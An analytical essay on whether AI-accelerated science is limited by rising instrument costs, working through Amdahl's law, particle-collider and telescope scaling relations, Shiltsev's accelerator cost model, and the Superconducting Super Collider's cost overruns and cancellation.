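# Rising Capital Costs of Experimental Frontiers, from Chip Factories to Particle Colliders

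## What would it mean for an experiment's cost to be beyond the reach of faster thinking?

Frontier instruments are the machines, plants and studies that let people do or learn something that no existing equipment allows. A particle collider, for example, smashes particles together at energies that no earlier machine reached, and physicists search the debris for effects that appear only at those energies. Other examples are the factories that make the most advanced computer chips, the lithography machines that print the chips' circuits, experimental fusion reactors, large telescopes, and clinical trials that test whether a new drug works in thousands of patients.

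In several of these fields, each generation of instruments costs more than the last. Rock's law is the rule of thumb that the price of a leading chip factory doubles every few years, and Eroom's law is the tendency of drug development to get exponentially slower and more expensive.

Some sceptics argue that faster-thinking AI will not speed science up much, because physical bottlenecks keep making frontier instruments more expensive. Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* makes a version of this argument about bottlenecks in general. It sorts whatever slows a scientific project into five groups: deep insight, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital (such as ten-billion-dollar telescopes), and proving that something is correct or safe. Duraisamy thinks AI mainly relieves the shortage of insight and routine labour. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*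 makes a similar argument about biomedical research, where cells have to grow, mice have to breed and patients have to enrol.

MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) lists some much more optimistic forecasts from the leaders of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects 50 to 100 years of biological and medical research to fit into five to ten, and Sam Altman of OpenAI includes "the discovery of all of physics" among the achievements he expects. If the sceptics are right, such forecasts will fail in every field that has to wait for a bigger machine or a longer trial, however capable the AI becomes. The dispute also bears on how fast AI itself can improve, because the pace of chip fabrication may limit its progress, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

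### What a price consists of

The claim that instruments are getting more expensive could refer to either of two prices. Frontier cost is the price of an instrument that goes beyond what any existing instrument can do. Reproduction cost is the price today of matching a capability that was once the frontier. One can rise while the other falls. Reading a human genome was once a frontier project, and Amodei notes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that the cost of sequencing has since fallen by several orders of magnitude. A hospital that wants a genome read pays that lower price, but a physicist who wants collisions at an energy nobody has reached can't get them from a cheap copy of an older collider.

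An instrument's price has three parts. The physical floor is the least a given method can cost, as set by physical law and the materials the method needs. Design-dependent cost is whatever a better design, material or method would remove. Execution cost is what error, rework, delay, stretched funding and poor management add.

Suppose a machine costs $10 billion, of which the best possible design would save $4 billion and avoiding delay and rework would save $2 billion. The remaining $4 billion is the floor, the least the machine could cost unless the builders changed their method. These figures are invented, and real accounts do not show the split. Engineers can say that the floor is no higher than the cost of the cheapest design they know of, minus the waste in building it. They learn how much lower it is only when somebody finds a better design. A price that has risen for decades is therefore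 weak evidence of a high floor, since builders who kept enlarging a familiar design would also see prices rise.

A cost floor applies to a method, not to the goal it serves. Working out the three-dimensional shape of one protein in the laboratory used to take a whole PhD thesis, Duraisamy writes, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's prediction program, does it in seconds. The laboratory method did not get cheaper, but for many purposes biologists could stop using it. Duraisamy adds two qualifications that matter for repeating this success elsewhere. AlphaFold solved one problem, predicting a protein's static shape from its sequence, and it learned from laboratory-measured structures that he guesses took about 100,000 PhD-years to produce.

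Amodei expects AI to get around some limits that bind in the short run. For example, it might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what now takes experiments on live animals. He treats only some limits, such as physical laws, as absolute. But he also names particle physics as a field where intelligence is limited by a lack of data. Its theorists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligent theorists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

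An experiment's cost is beyond the reach of faster thinking if no improvement in design or execution, and no other method of reaching the same goal, could lower it. It is very hard to show that no other method would cost less, because nobody can rule out methods they haven't thought of. People who argue that an instrument must be expensive usually show only the minimum cost of the method in use.

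### Money and clock time

A project can be slow without being expensive, and what fixes one problem often doesn't fix the other. Clock time is how long a physical or biological process takes, no matter how fast the people or machines planning it think. Meyer, in *AI accelerating scientific discovery*, gives the example of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that makes new materials. It worked through 58 target materials in 17 days, a pace limited by its furnaces. More money would buy more furnaces, and twice as many could bake about twice as many samples, but each sample would take just as long.

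Extra furnaces help only when experiments can run in parallel. Amodei notes that many scientific experiments must run in sequence because each builds on the result of the last. Ten three-month experiments run this way take two and a half years, whatever the budget.

Clock time, like the floor, depends on the method. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites an automated materials platform that reportedly cut the time for sintering, the heating that fuses a powder into a solid, from 2–6 hours to ten minutes. Other waits look much harder to shorten, such as that of a researcher surveyed for the paper who had studied an effect that appears three months after a treatment.

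Many of the delays in science don't come from physical processes. Hebenstreit and colleagues report average ethics approval times of 50 to 138 days. In one study they cite, peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spent only about six hours on each review per round. These delays belong with execution cost because nothing in nature fixes their length, but an AI that writes faster doesn't remove them either.

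Blekhman describes a San Francisco start-up, Capable, that says it can go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform does the AI design. The company got its speed largely by building its own animal facility, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. Blekhman takes this as proof that the gain did not come from AI, which seems right. But the example also counts against a strong reading of his argument, because much of the wait that Capable removed was time spent in a queue, which money and planning can shorten.

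### How many researchers a doubling takes

The best-known measurement of rising research costs concerns chips. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a growth rate of 35 per cent a year. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up this doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

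The figure is based on research productivity, the progress achieved per unit of research effort. For chips, this is the yearly growth rate of transistor density divided by the effective number of researchers. Density kept growing at about the same rate while that number rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by the same factor. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in the working paper of the same title, put the fall at 6.8 per cent a year, so productivity halved about every ten years.

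Bloom and colleagues calculated the number of "researchers" from spending, not from a head count. They added up the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chip equipment, then divided it by the average income of university-educated men in the United States. The result is the number of skilled people that the money could have hired. Some of the money went on laboratory equipment and materials, but the method converts that into notional salaries too, so the study has no separate figure for instruments. It also leaves out the price of the factory, which firms book as investment and not as research. The 18-fold rise in effort therefore doesn't show how much the price of a lithography machine or a clean room rose.

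Every version of the calculation shows a large increase, but its size depends on whose spending is counted. Weighting each firm's research by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors gives a factor of 8. Counting only Intel and its rival AMD gives a factor of 352, probably mostly because Intel was a tiny firm in 1971.

Another objection, from the commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on the paper, is that it is odd to treat exponential growth as normal. After some 25 doublings, chips were more than 30 million times as dense as at the start. Going from 32 million to 64 million is a different job from going from one to two, so it is no surprise that it takes more people. This is a fair complaint about the word "harder", but it doesn't change the numbers, which a forecaster needs to estimate what the next doubling will take.

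The 18-fold rise in effort complicates the sceptical view of AI. If the extra effort was mostly engineers' thinking, cheap artificial engineers would meet chipmakers' main need, and the rise is a reason to expect a lot from AI. If it was mostly test equipment and trial production, AI would help less. The study converts both into wages, so it cannot show which it was.

### Amdahl's law

The usual tool for turning such considerations into a forecast comes from computing. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl considered how much a machine gains from extra processors when only part of its work can be shared among them. His answer, now known as Amdahl's law, applies to any process with a part that speeds up and a part that does not:

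speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before.

Suppose a ten-year project consists of four years of thinking (reading, designing, analysing and writing) and six years of building and running things, so that p, the share AI can speed up, is 0.4. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the four years shrink to about five months and the project takes 6.4 years. If thinking becomes instant, the project still takes six years, so the maximum speed-up is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Thinking ten times faster already saves 3.6 of the four years, and going from a hundred times faster to a thousand saves only about two more weeks.

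The possible speed-up therefore depends almost entirely on p, and estimates of p vary widely. Duraisamy guesses 90 per cent for pure mathematics, which allows a tenfold speed-up, and 30 per cent for commercial aviation, which allows a 1.4-fold one. Blekhman supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5 per cent of a biomedical project, so speeding them up a hundredfold would save less than 5 per cent of the time. But Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers, who put the cognitive share of their own projects, which averaged 72 months, at 73 per cent. That would allow a speed-up of about 3.7.

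The gap comes mostly from different definitions of thinking. Blekhman's 5 per cent covers two tasks, while Hebenstreit and colleagues count everything except physically running experiments as cognitive, including data analysis, ethics approval and the months a manuscript spends with a journal. Much of that time is spent waiting for other people, which an AI author cannot speed up alone.

Hebenstreit and colleagues also give an example in which thinking and laboratory work speed up by different amounts. Their hypothetical 36-month project consists of 24 months of cognitive work, nine months of laboratory work that robots could speed up, and three months of biological processes that nothing can speed up. If only the thinking becomes a hundred times faster, the project takes 12.2 months, about a third of the original time. If the laboratory work also becomes 25 times faster, the project takes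 3.6 months, and the biological processes take up 83 per cent of that time, compared with about 8 per cent originally.

All these calculations rest on a weak assumption, that the remaining work stays constant. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists a fixed split between the two parts among the formula's assumptions, which it argues modern computers no longer satisfy. The assumption is even weaker for research. In the ten-year project, building and running things takes six years because of what somebody decided to build and run, and better thinking could change that decision. If a simulation or a cleverer design let the team skip a third of the experiments, the project would take four years and the speed-up would be 2.5. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out the replacement of experiments by simulation because it was too hard to predict, and Duraisamy admits that the proportions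 could shift once AI crosses some threshold.

The remaining work can also grow. Anthropic reports that as AI wrote more of its code, human review became a new bottleneck, and that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. A laboratory that generates hypotheses a hundred times faster may end up with a longer queue for the same microscope. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) draws on a counterpart to Amdahl's law that John Gustafson published in 1988: people with more computing power often do more work in the same time instead of finishing the old work sooner. A research group that did this would get more science out of its ten years but show no speed-up under Amdahl's formula. Economists would call thinking and experiments complementary inputs here, because more of one adds little without more of the other.

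How much the six years can shrink depends on what fills them. Experiments in AI research are computations, and better planning can eliminate many runs. METR (2026), a group that measures what AI models can do, lists shortages of data, computing power and experiments as reasons an acceleration there might stall, but still cannot rule out a substantial one. Good prediction could also remove most of the prototypes from a project that spends those years testing one after another. But if the aim is to learn what a drug does to people who take it for decades, even Anthropic concedes that more intelligence cannot supply the answer early.

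## Why does physics make some frontier instruments so large?

Many instruments are big because their performance depends on their size. A scaling relation is a formula that gives the size, power or cost needed for a given performance, and the clearest examples come from particle colliders and telescopes. Some scaling relations follow from physical law, so better ideas will not change them. Others are curves fitted to past prices, which are much weaker evidence of a limit.

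### The size of a ring

A ring collider uses magnets to steer two particle beams around a tunnel in opposite directions, thousands of times a second, and cross them inside detectors. Physicists measure beam energy in TeV (trillions of electronvolts) or GeV (billions). When two beams of equal energy meet head-on, the collision energy is twice the energy of each beam.

A magnetic field bends the path of a charged particle into a circle. A more energetic particle is harder to bend, so its circle is wider, and a stronger field makes the circle tighter. For a proton, electron or muon (a heavier relative of the electron) moving at almost the speed of light, the radius is r = E/(0.3B), where r is in metres, the beam energy E is in GeV and the magnetic field B is in tesla. The 0.3 is the speed of light in these units. Multiplying by 2π gives the circumference:

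C = 2πE / (0.3B)

A 5 TeV (5,000 GeV) muon beam in an average field of 10 tesla needs a ring with a circumference of 2π × 5,000 / 3 metres, or about 10.5 km. A proton beam of the same energy needs a ring of the same size, because the particle's mass does not appear in the formula.

B is the average field around the whole ring, which is lower than the field inside the magnets because detectors and accelerating equipment take up part of the ring. The magnets of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the most powerful collider in operation, reach 8.33 tesla but fill only about 66 per cent of the ring, according to *The Case for Space-Based Particle Colliders* (Danchev, Dyer and colleagues, 2026). The average is therefore 5.5 tesla, and for the LHC's 7 TeV beams the formula gives 26.7 km, within a few hundred metres of the tunnel's actual length.

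A designer who wants twice the energy from a ring needs twice the circumference or twice the field.

### Why electrons need a different machine

Charged particles emit light, called synchrotron radiation, when magnets bend their path. The energy a particle loses this way on each lap is proportional to the fourth power of its energy-to-mass ratio and inversely proportional to the radius of the curve. A proton is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, so at the same energy and radius an electron loses about 11 trillion times as much energy per lap as a proton.

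Danchev and colleagues calculate that a proton in the LHC loses only 6,700 of its 7 trillion electronvolts per lap to synchrotron radiation. For an electron of the same energy in the same ring, the formula gives a loss per lap of more than 10,000 times the electron's energy, so it would lose nearly all of it within a tiny fraction of a lap.

Electron rings work at lower energies. In a ring of about 100 km, a 125 GeV electron loses roughly 2 GeV per lap, which the machine has to replace. At 250 GeV the loss is 16 times as large, about 33 GeV per lap, or 13 per cent of the beam's energy. Reducing it to 2 GeV would take a ring 16 times as wide. This is why Shiltsev (2015), in *Crystal Ball*, puts the practical limit of electron rings at a collision energy of about 0.25 TeV.

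The same problem affects protons at much higher energies, and Shiltsev expects no proton rings beyond about 100 TeV. Danchev and colleagues put the radiated power at 7.8 kilowatts for the LHC and 4.7 megawatts for a proposed 100 TeV proton ring. The radiation strikes close to magnets that must be kept within a few degrees of absolute zero, and removing one watt of heat at that temperature takes hundreds of watts of electricity.

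Electrons can avoid the curve in a linear collider, which fires two beams at each other down straight tunnels. Each particle passes every accelerating section only once, so the length needed for each beam is its energy divided by the gradient, the energy gained per metre. Shiltsev (2019), in *Electron Lenses, Tevatron and Selected Topics in Accelerators*, reports that a group at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, reached 31.5 million electronvolts per metre in 2017 with superconducting cavities, the metal chambers in which radio waves push the particles along. At that gradient, two 5 TeV beams would need about 320 km of accelerator in total. Electrons also radiate when the two bunches collide, which limits the energy of linear electron colliders. Shiltsev thinks they are impractical above about 3 TeV.

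### What the energy costs

The ring formula gives a length and says nothing about money. To connect the two, Shiltsev (2014), in *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators*, collected the costs of 17 large accelerators, some of them built and some only designed in detail. He found that three quantities were enough to reproduce them:

cost = α√(length / 10 km) + β√(energy / 1 TeV) + γ√(power / 100 MW)

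The length covers all the tunnels, the energy is the collision energy, and the power is the electricity demand of the whole site. The coefficients α and γ are both $2 billion in 2014 dollars. β is $1 billion for ordinary magnets, $2 billion for superconducting magnets, $8 billion for ordinary accelerating cavities and $10 billion for superconducting ones. So at the same collision energy, the energy term is about five times as large for an accelerator with a long line of cavities as for a ring of superconducting magnets, where the beam passes through a few cavities over and over.

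The formula matches the 17 costs to within about 30 per cent. It estimates the cost of building a machine on an empty site under American accounting, which includes research, engineering design, management and a reserve for unexpected costs. Shiltsev estimates that this total is 2.0 to 2.5 times the European figure for the same machine, because European accounts mainly cover industrial contracts and associated labour. Comparing American and European estimates without correcting for this difference can make it look as if the price has doubled when it hasn't.

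The Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, which Congress cancelled in 1993, would have had 87 km of tunnels, a collision energy of 40 TeV and a power demand of about 100 megawatts. By the formula, the tunnels would cost 2 × √8.7 = $5.9 billion, the magnets 2 × √40 = $12.6 billion and the power supply $2 billion, for a total of about $20.5 billion. Shiltsev's range, based on the project's own estimates, is $19–25 billion. The match is only limited evidence for the formula, because the Super Collider is one of the 17 machines used to derive it.

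Shiltsev (2017), in *Considerations on Energy Frontier Colliders after LHC*, did the same calculation for the LHC as if CERN, the European laboratory that runs it, had built it without any existing facilities. He also did it for a 100 TeV proton ring as designers envisioned it in 2014.

| Proton collider | Collision energy | Tunnels | Site power | Cost from the formula | Cost per TeV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
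| LHC, from scratch | 14 TeV | 40 km | 150 MW | $14 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Super Collider | 40 TeV | 87 km | 100 MW | $20.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 100 TeV ring | 100 TeV | 100 km | 400 MW | $30.3 billion | $0.3 billion |

A collider's total cost rises with its energy, but its cost per TeV falls. A collider with seven times the LHC's energy would cost a little over twice as much. Physicists can't reach that energy by building several smaller machines, because ten 10 TeV colliders can't produce a 100 TeV collision. Shiltsev guessed in 2014 that the world could afford about $10 billion for a single collider if it spent a third of its particle physics budget on it for a decade.

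The square root is an empirical approximation. Shiltsev justifies it by the large fixed costs of any accelerator, such as management, design and the smaller machines that feed the main ring, which a bigger project spreads over more energy. He also points to other industries, where the cost of tunnels and transformers often grows more slowly than their size. When he fitted the exponents to the data, he got values close to 0.5 for the tunnels and accelerating equipment, but 1.0 for the power supply, with a wide margin of error. He used 0.5 for all three because the simpler formula fitted about as well. The square root can't hold indefinitely, because at a fixed field a ring of ten times the energy needs ten times the length of magnets, and at some point the cost of the metal alone must grow in proportion.

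Besides money, a large collider needs skilled workers, who are scarce. Shiltsev cites a rule of thumb that one accelerator expert can sensibly spend about $1 million a year, and he estimates that the world has 1,200 to 1,500 accelerator physicists and experienced engineers. One proposed linear collider would need some 13,000 person-years of skilled work. If AI could do part of that work, it would ease the shortage, but people would still have to install the magnets.

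### Mirrors

A telescope's mirror collects light in proportion to its area, so a mirror twice as wide collects four times as much. Its width also limits the detail it can show. Light waves spread out a little after meeting any edge, an effect known as diffraction, and two stars blur into one if the angle between them is smaller than about

θ = 1.22 λ / D

where λ is the wavelength of the light, D is the diameter of the mirror and θ comes out in radians. For green light, a mirror of 8.2 metres can separate stars 0.017 arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The 39-metre Extremely Large Telescope, under construction in Chile, could manage about 0.0035, provided its optics correct for the shimmer of the atmosphere. Chip makers face a version of the same limit when they print circuits.

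At a given wavelength, the width of a single mirror limits how sharp its image can be, but better engineering can lower the price of a telescope of that width. Van Belle, Meinel and Meinel (2021), in *The Scaling Relationship Between Telescope Cost and Aperture Size*, gathered the costs of ground-based telescopes from the past century, up to the early 2000s. For telescopes from before 1980, cost grew as the diameter to the power 2.8, so doubling the diameter multiplied the price by seven. For later telescopes with one-piece mirrors, the exponent was about 2.5, and doubling the diameter multiplied the price by 5.7. Since doubling the diameter collects four times the light, cost rose faster than the light collected in both periods.

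They trace the excess to two structures that grow with volume. The frame, which has to hold the telescope's shape against gravity as it tilts, fills a rough hemisphere behind the mirror, and the dome has to enclose the whole instrument. Both tend to grow as the cube of the mirror's diameter, while the mirror's surface grows only as the square.

The improvement around 1980 came from more compact telescope designs. Computer control allowed a simpler mount that turns up and down and from side to side, and mirrors with shorter focal lengths allowed shorter tubes and smaller domes. The next improvement was the segmented mirror, a set of smaller mirrors that computers keep aligned to act as one surface. The 10-metre Keck telescope in Hawaii pioneered this design. *Exploring the trade-space of distributed aperture telescopes for faint-object spectroscopy* (Grosson, Lokhorst and McConnachie, 2026)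 puts its cost at $283 million in 2025 dollars, compared with $318 million for the Japanese Subaru telescope, which has a one-piece mirror 8.2 metres wide.

Building a telescope mirror from segments saves money partly through repetition. Stahl, Henrichs and colleagues (2012), in *Update on multi-variable parametric cost models for ground and space telescopes*, estimate that the cost of a batch of segments rises as the number of segments to the power 0.7, so doubling the number cuts the average cost of each by about a fifth. The estimate is based on only five segmented or multi-mirror telescopes.

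For very large telescopes, it matters a lot whether segmented mirrors only lowered the cost curve or also flattened it. Van Belle and colleagues expected each new technology to cut prices by a factor of two or three without changing the exponent. *Genesis of the James Webb Space Telescope Architecture* (2025) takes the same view of efforts to break the curve for space telescopes. But Grosson and colleagues, with two more decades of data, found an exponent of 2.0 ± 0.3 for segmented telescopes. At an exponent of 2.0, a square metre of mirror costs the same at any size. The exponent for one-piece mirrors stayed at 2.5 ± 0.2.

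I would not rely much on the lower figure. It comes from seven telescopes, and the three largest, which influence the slope most, are unfinished and have very different estimated costs. The Thirty Meter Telescope is estimated at about $3.0 billion, and the wider Extremely Large Telescope at $1.6 billion.

### Ways round a scaling relation

Stronger magnets are the most direct way to shrink a ring. The LHC's magnets reach 8.33 tesla. In *Muon Collider*, Palmer, Schulte and Shiltsev (2026) describe 11-tesla magnets for a first 3 TeV machine, which would use a niobium-tin superconductor developed for the LHC's upgrade. For a later 10 TeV machine, they want 14-tesla magnets made with high-temperature superconductors, which they consider less mature.

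Stronger magnets would cut a collider's cost proportionally less than its length. Shiltsev estimates that the tunnels for the 100 TeV ring would cost $6.3 billion and the magnets $20 billion. Doubling the field would halve the tunnels' length but save less than $2 billion, and only if the stronger magnets cost no more per TeV. The beam would also radiate more. Danchev and colleagues note that at a given energy, the radiated power rises in proportion to the field because the curve is tighter. Fusion engineers expect a larger benefit from stronger magnets.

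Another way is to use muons instead of electrons. A muon is about 207 times as heavy as an electron, so at the same energy and radius it radiates 207⁴, or about 1.8 billion, times less. Muons can therefore circulate at much higher energies than electrons. They also use their energy more fully than protons do, because a proton's energy is shared among the smaller particles inside it and only a fraction goes into any one collision. A muon has no parts, so all its energy is available. Palmer and colleagues estimate that a muon collider of 10 to 14 TeV would match a proton collider of about 100 TeV for some processes and about 200 TeV for others. The ring would shrink from around 90 km to 11.4 km for roughly the same physics goal.

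The drawback is that muons decay. At rest they last 2.2 microseconds on average. At 5 TeV, relativity stretches that to about a tenth of a second, enough for some 3,000 laps in a 10-tesla ring. The number of laps is the same at any energy, because the muon's lifetime and the ring's length both grow in proportion to energy. The machine must make the muons, squeeze them into a narrow beam and accelerate them before they decay.

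Because the acceleration must be so fast, the ring formula again requires a large ring. So far, only ordinary magnets can change their field within a few thousandths of a second, and they reach only about 1.8 tesla. Even when designers combine them with superconducting magnets of fixed strength, the last accelerating ring is about 35 km long, three times the length of the collider it feeds. The existing LHC tunnel at CERN could house such rings, but that would limit the collision energy to 7.6 TeV.

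Nobody has built a muon collider. The MICE experiment in Britain showed that passing muons through liquid hydrogen or lithium hydride narrows the beam, but it tested only a single cooling stage, without the acceleration that has to follow each stage. Palmer and colleagues, who are among the concept's developers, find no fundamental barrier. Their schedule allows about seven years for technology development, seven to ten for a demonstration, five for preparation and nine for construction, assuming that things go well and money arrives on time. They expect machine learning to help improve the cooling channel's design, but most of the 28 to 31 years would go to building and testing hardware.

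Higher gradients would shorten straight accelerators. Ordinary metal cavities have reached about 100 million electronvolts per metre in a test facility, but electrical breakdown sets in at higher fields. A plasma is a gas whose atoms have already lost electrons, so it cannot break down in the same way. In a plasma wakefield accelerator, a short laser pulse or a dense bunch of particles pushes the plasma's electrons aside. The electrons rush back behind it, creating a wave whose very strong electric field accelerates a trailing bunch of particles.

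In 2017, Shiltsev put the accelerating gradient within a single plasma stage at 10 to 50 GeV per metre, hundreds of times what metal cavities achieve. Collider designs at the time averaged only about 2 GeV per metre, partly because they needed many stages with space between them. He also listed poor energy efficiency, extremely tight alignment requirements and beam scattering in the plasma as unsolved problems. Single stages have since reached around 10 GeV, but a 5 TeV beam would need some 500 of them in a row, and no collider uses the method as of 2026.

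Plasma acceleration also shows that a machine could be a tenth as long and still cost far more. In 2014 Shiltsev asked how cheap a new technology would have to be to reach 100 TeV with 10 km of tunnel, 100 megawatts and $10 billion. The tunnel and power supply would take $4 billion, leaving $6 billion for acceleration. His cost coefficient for acceleration, β, would therefore have to be $0.6 billion, and he estimated that it was at least 30 to 100 times higher for wakefield methods. However, he expected the price of high-power lasers to fall quickly.

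When astronomers need to collect a lot of light but don't need fine detail, they can save money by pointing many small telescopes at the same object and adding the images by computer. The result has the sensitivity of one large mirror and the sharpness of a small one. Grosson and colleagues simulated an array that would match a five-hour observation of a faint galaxy by an 8.2-metre telescope in Chile. The array needed 500 off-the-shelf half-metre telescopes, at an estimated $60 million, while the large telescope alone cost about $500 million. The estimate leaves out some of the work of integrating the parts, and the team had not yet built a prototype. Even so, for galaxies like this one, astronomers can gain sensitivity without paying for a wider mirror.

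### What a fitted cost curve can show

A cost curve shows what instruments of a given size typically cost. The minimum cost set by physics can be no higher than the cost of the cheapest instrument of that size, which may be well below the curve. One 8.2-metre unit of Europe's Very Large Telescope cost about 2.5 times as much as the 8.1-metre Gemini telescope, in same-year dollars. Some of that difference may come from which expenses each project counted. *Scenarios of future annual carbon footprints of astronomical research infrastructures* (2024) reports a wide scatter of costs around its fitted curves.

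The exponent depends on what the analyst holds constant. Stahl and colleagues got 1.4 for the optics and support structure of ground telescopes when diameter was the only variable, and 1.7 when they included the year of development and the wavelength. The exponent rose because people tend to build the largest telescope they can afford, so large telescopes also tend to be recent and benefit from better technology. Stahl and colleagues estimate that technology halves the cost of a ground telescope of a given size about every 20 years. A curve that ignores dates therefore understates how much size adds to cost. Shiltsev's square-root formula may also understate the effect of size, since he remarks that it seems to include the progress engineers made as accelerators grew.

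Meinel (1979), in *Cost Scaling Laws Applicable To Very Large Optical Telescopes*, found that cost rose with diameter to a power near 2.0, rather than the usual 2.7, when he compared only telescopes of similar sophistication. *Cost Scaling Laws and Their Origin* (1984) shows that such power laws approximate sums of several terms. If mirror cost rises as the square of the diameter and dome cost as the cube, the total will approximate a 2.5 power over a limited range and a steeper one at larger diameters.

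So these curves are useful for comparing related designs and for spotting suspicious estimates. If a proposal comes in at a third of the price on the curve, its backers should explain why. Stahl and colleagues warn against using their models to predict the cost of a particular telescope, and Shiltsev says his formula is no substitute for a detailed estimate. A curve is weaker still as evidence about a technology nobody has built.

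An argument that costs have a real floor would have to start from quantities that physics fixes. A proton ring with 50 TeV beams and 16-tesla magnets must be about 91 km around, but physics does not fix the price of a metre of tunnel or magnet. If tunnels cost a fifth as much, the $30.3 billion estimate from Shiltsev's formula would fall to about $25 billion, and if magnets cost a fifth as much, it would fall to about $14 billion. In 2015 Shiltsev named magnets three to five times cheaper per TeV as the main goal for long-term research, and thought they might take two decades to develop.

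## What has happened to the price of the next particle collider?

For decades, each new collider reached much higher energies than the last. Physicists chart this history on a Livingston plot, named after M. Stanley Livingston, who in the 1950s plotted the energy of successive accelerators against time on a logarithmic scale. The points fell close to a straight line, which means energy was multiplying by about the same factor every few years.

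Growth in collision energy has since slowed. CERN's Intersecting Storage Rings collided protons at about 0.06 TeV in the early 1970s, and the Tevatron at Fermilab reached 1.8 TeV in the late 1980s, so collision energy doubled about every three years. The LHC reached 13 TeV in 2015, a doubling every ten years. CERN's proposed successor would collide protons at 85 TeV from about 2074, a doubling every 22 years.

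Palmer and colleagues attribute the slowdown in the growth of collision energy to the physical limits of conventional electron and proton machines. Those limits explain much of the slowdown forecast for the coming decades, but it began when the Superconducting Super Collider was left unfinished. That machine was to collide protons at 40 TeV, and had it opened around 2000, collision energy would have kept doubling about every three years until then.

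### The Super Collider

The US Department of Energy first estimated that the Super Collider would cost $4.4 billion in 1988 dollars, or $5.3 billion after allowing for inflation during construction. By 1989 the estimate was $5.9 billion, and a senior official said the department would build the collider for that sum or not at all, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Looking Back* (1993). Late that year it became clear that reducing the risk of missing the planned collision rate would cost about $2 billion more, according to Riordan's *A bridge too far* (2016). The department's 1991 estimate was $8.25 billion.

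In June 1993 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, testified that the total would exceed $11 billion. GAO's *Federal Research* (1993), a summary of that testimony, gives two large reasons. The department had left out $1.2 billion of costs that it expected others to pay, and limits on annual funding would add $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion and lengthen the construction schedule. When a project gets less money each year than planned, it has to keep its managers, engineers and offices for longer and buy its equipment later at higher prices.

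Added to the 1991 estimate, these two items give $11.05–11.85 billion, enough to account for the whole increase since 1991. With the $2 billion for design risk, they also explain most of the rise since 1989. The sum is rough because the figures come from different years and use different price levels. The planned energy stayed at 40 TeV throughout, so higher energy cannot explain the doubling of the price. Part of the increase was the cost of making the design work, part was bookkeeping, and about $2 billion was execution cost caused by slower funding.

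Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, after spending about $2 billion, including money from Texas.

Riordan, a physicist and historian, argues that the Super Collider was too big for the people running it. American particle physicists had built their earlier machines at established laboratories with teams that knew each other. This one had to be built from scratch at a new site in Waxahachie, Texas, and many senior physicists didn't want to move there. The laboratory hired engineers from the shrinking defence industry, whose methods clashed with the physicists'. It began without a system for tracking cost and schedule, which was already required for defence projects of that size, and had a succession of acting or ineffectual project managers until 1992.

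Riordan thinks that by then a new project manager had brought the project under better control, too late to repair its reputation. But in mid-1993 GAO found that the tracking system still did not produce accurate monthly reports, because of problems with the baseline estimates and with how the project allocated costs among tasks.

The choice of site added to the project's cost. Estimates of what it could have saved by building next to Fermilab range from $495 million to $3.28 billion, and Riordan and his co-authors put the extra cost of Texas at about $2 billion, including both staff and buildings. Riordan doubts that the government could have avoided this expense. A project worth more than $5 billion and 2,000 jobs could not simply go to an existing laboratory, so the department had to invite bids from every state.

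AIP lists other causes, most of which have little to do with management. Congress was under heavy pressure to cut the deficit, and 81 of the 113 newly elected House members who voted on the collider opposed it. Few opponents attacked the science. Foreign governments had contributed little. The space station had many of the same problems but survived, AIP says, because it provided more jobs across more of the country.

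These explanations are compatible. Overruns gave a budget-cutting Congress a target, and because the foreign contribution was small, American taxpayers bore nearly all of the increase. Riordan also argues that a smaller American machine of about 20 TeV would probably have survived and found the Higgs boson, the particle whose discovery was the main goal, long before the LHC did. That claim is harder to assess. The Higgs turned out to be light enough for a smaller collider to produce, but the designers could not count on that when they chose 40 TeV. Even Riordan concedes that a 4–5 TeV machine proposed by Fermilab in 1983, one of the cheaper alternatives, probably would not have produced enough collisions.

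He thought the choice of 40 TeV was also partly political. European physicists could eventually put a proton collider of 14 TeV or more into a tunnel they were already digging, and an American machine of 20 TeV would have looked too much like it. When Wolfgang Panofsky, the founding director of the Stanford accelerator laboratory, suggested dropping to 35 TeV to save hundreds of millions of dollars, nearly everyone else objected.

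### How the LHC got built

The LHC also ran over budget. Its price rose by more than half, from 2.8 billion Swiss francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009. Including labour and equipment contributed by partner countries, the total approached $10 billion.

The Large Hadron Collider was still cheap compared with a collider on a new site, because CERN put it in the 27 km tunnel of its previous collider, the Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP), and supplied it with particles from accelerators the lab already owned. CERN had worked this way for decades, building each machine as an extension of the last, according to Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb's history of the Super Collider.

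Reuse also affects cost comparisons. By Riordan's reckoning, the Super Collider would have cost nearly 20 times as much as the Tevatron, for over 20 times the energy. Shiltsev's square-root formula suggests a cost ratio of four or five for two machines built from scratch. One reason for the gap is that Fermilab put the Tevatron in an existing tunnel. When a laboratory has no old tunnel to reuse, the price of its next machine jumps, even if tunnelling has not become more expensive.

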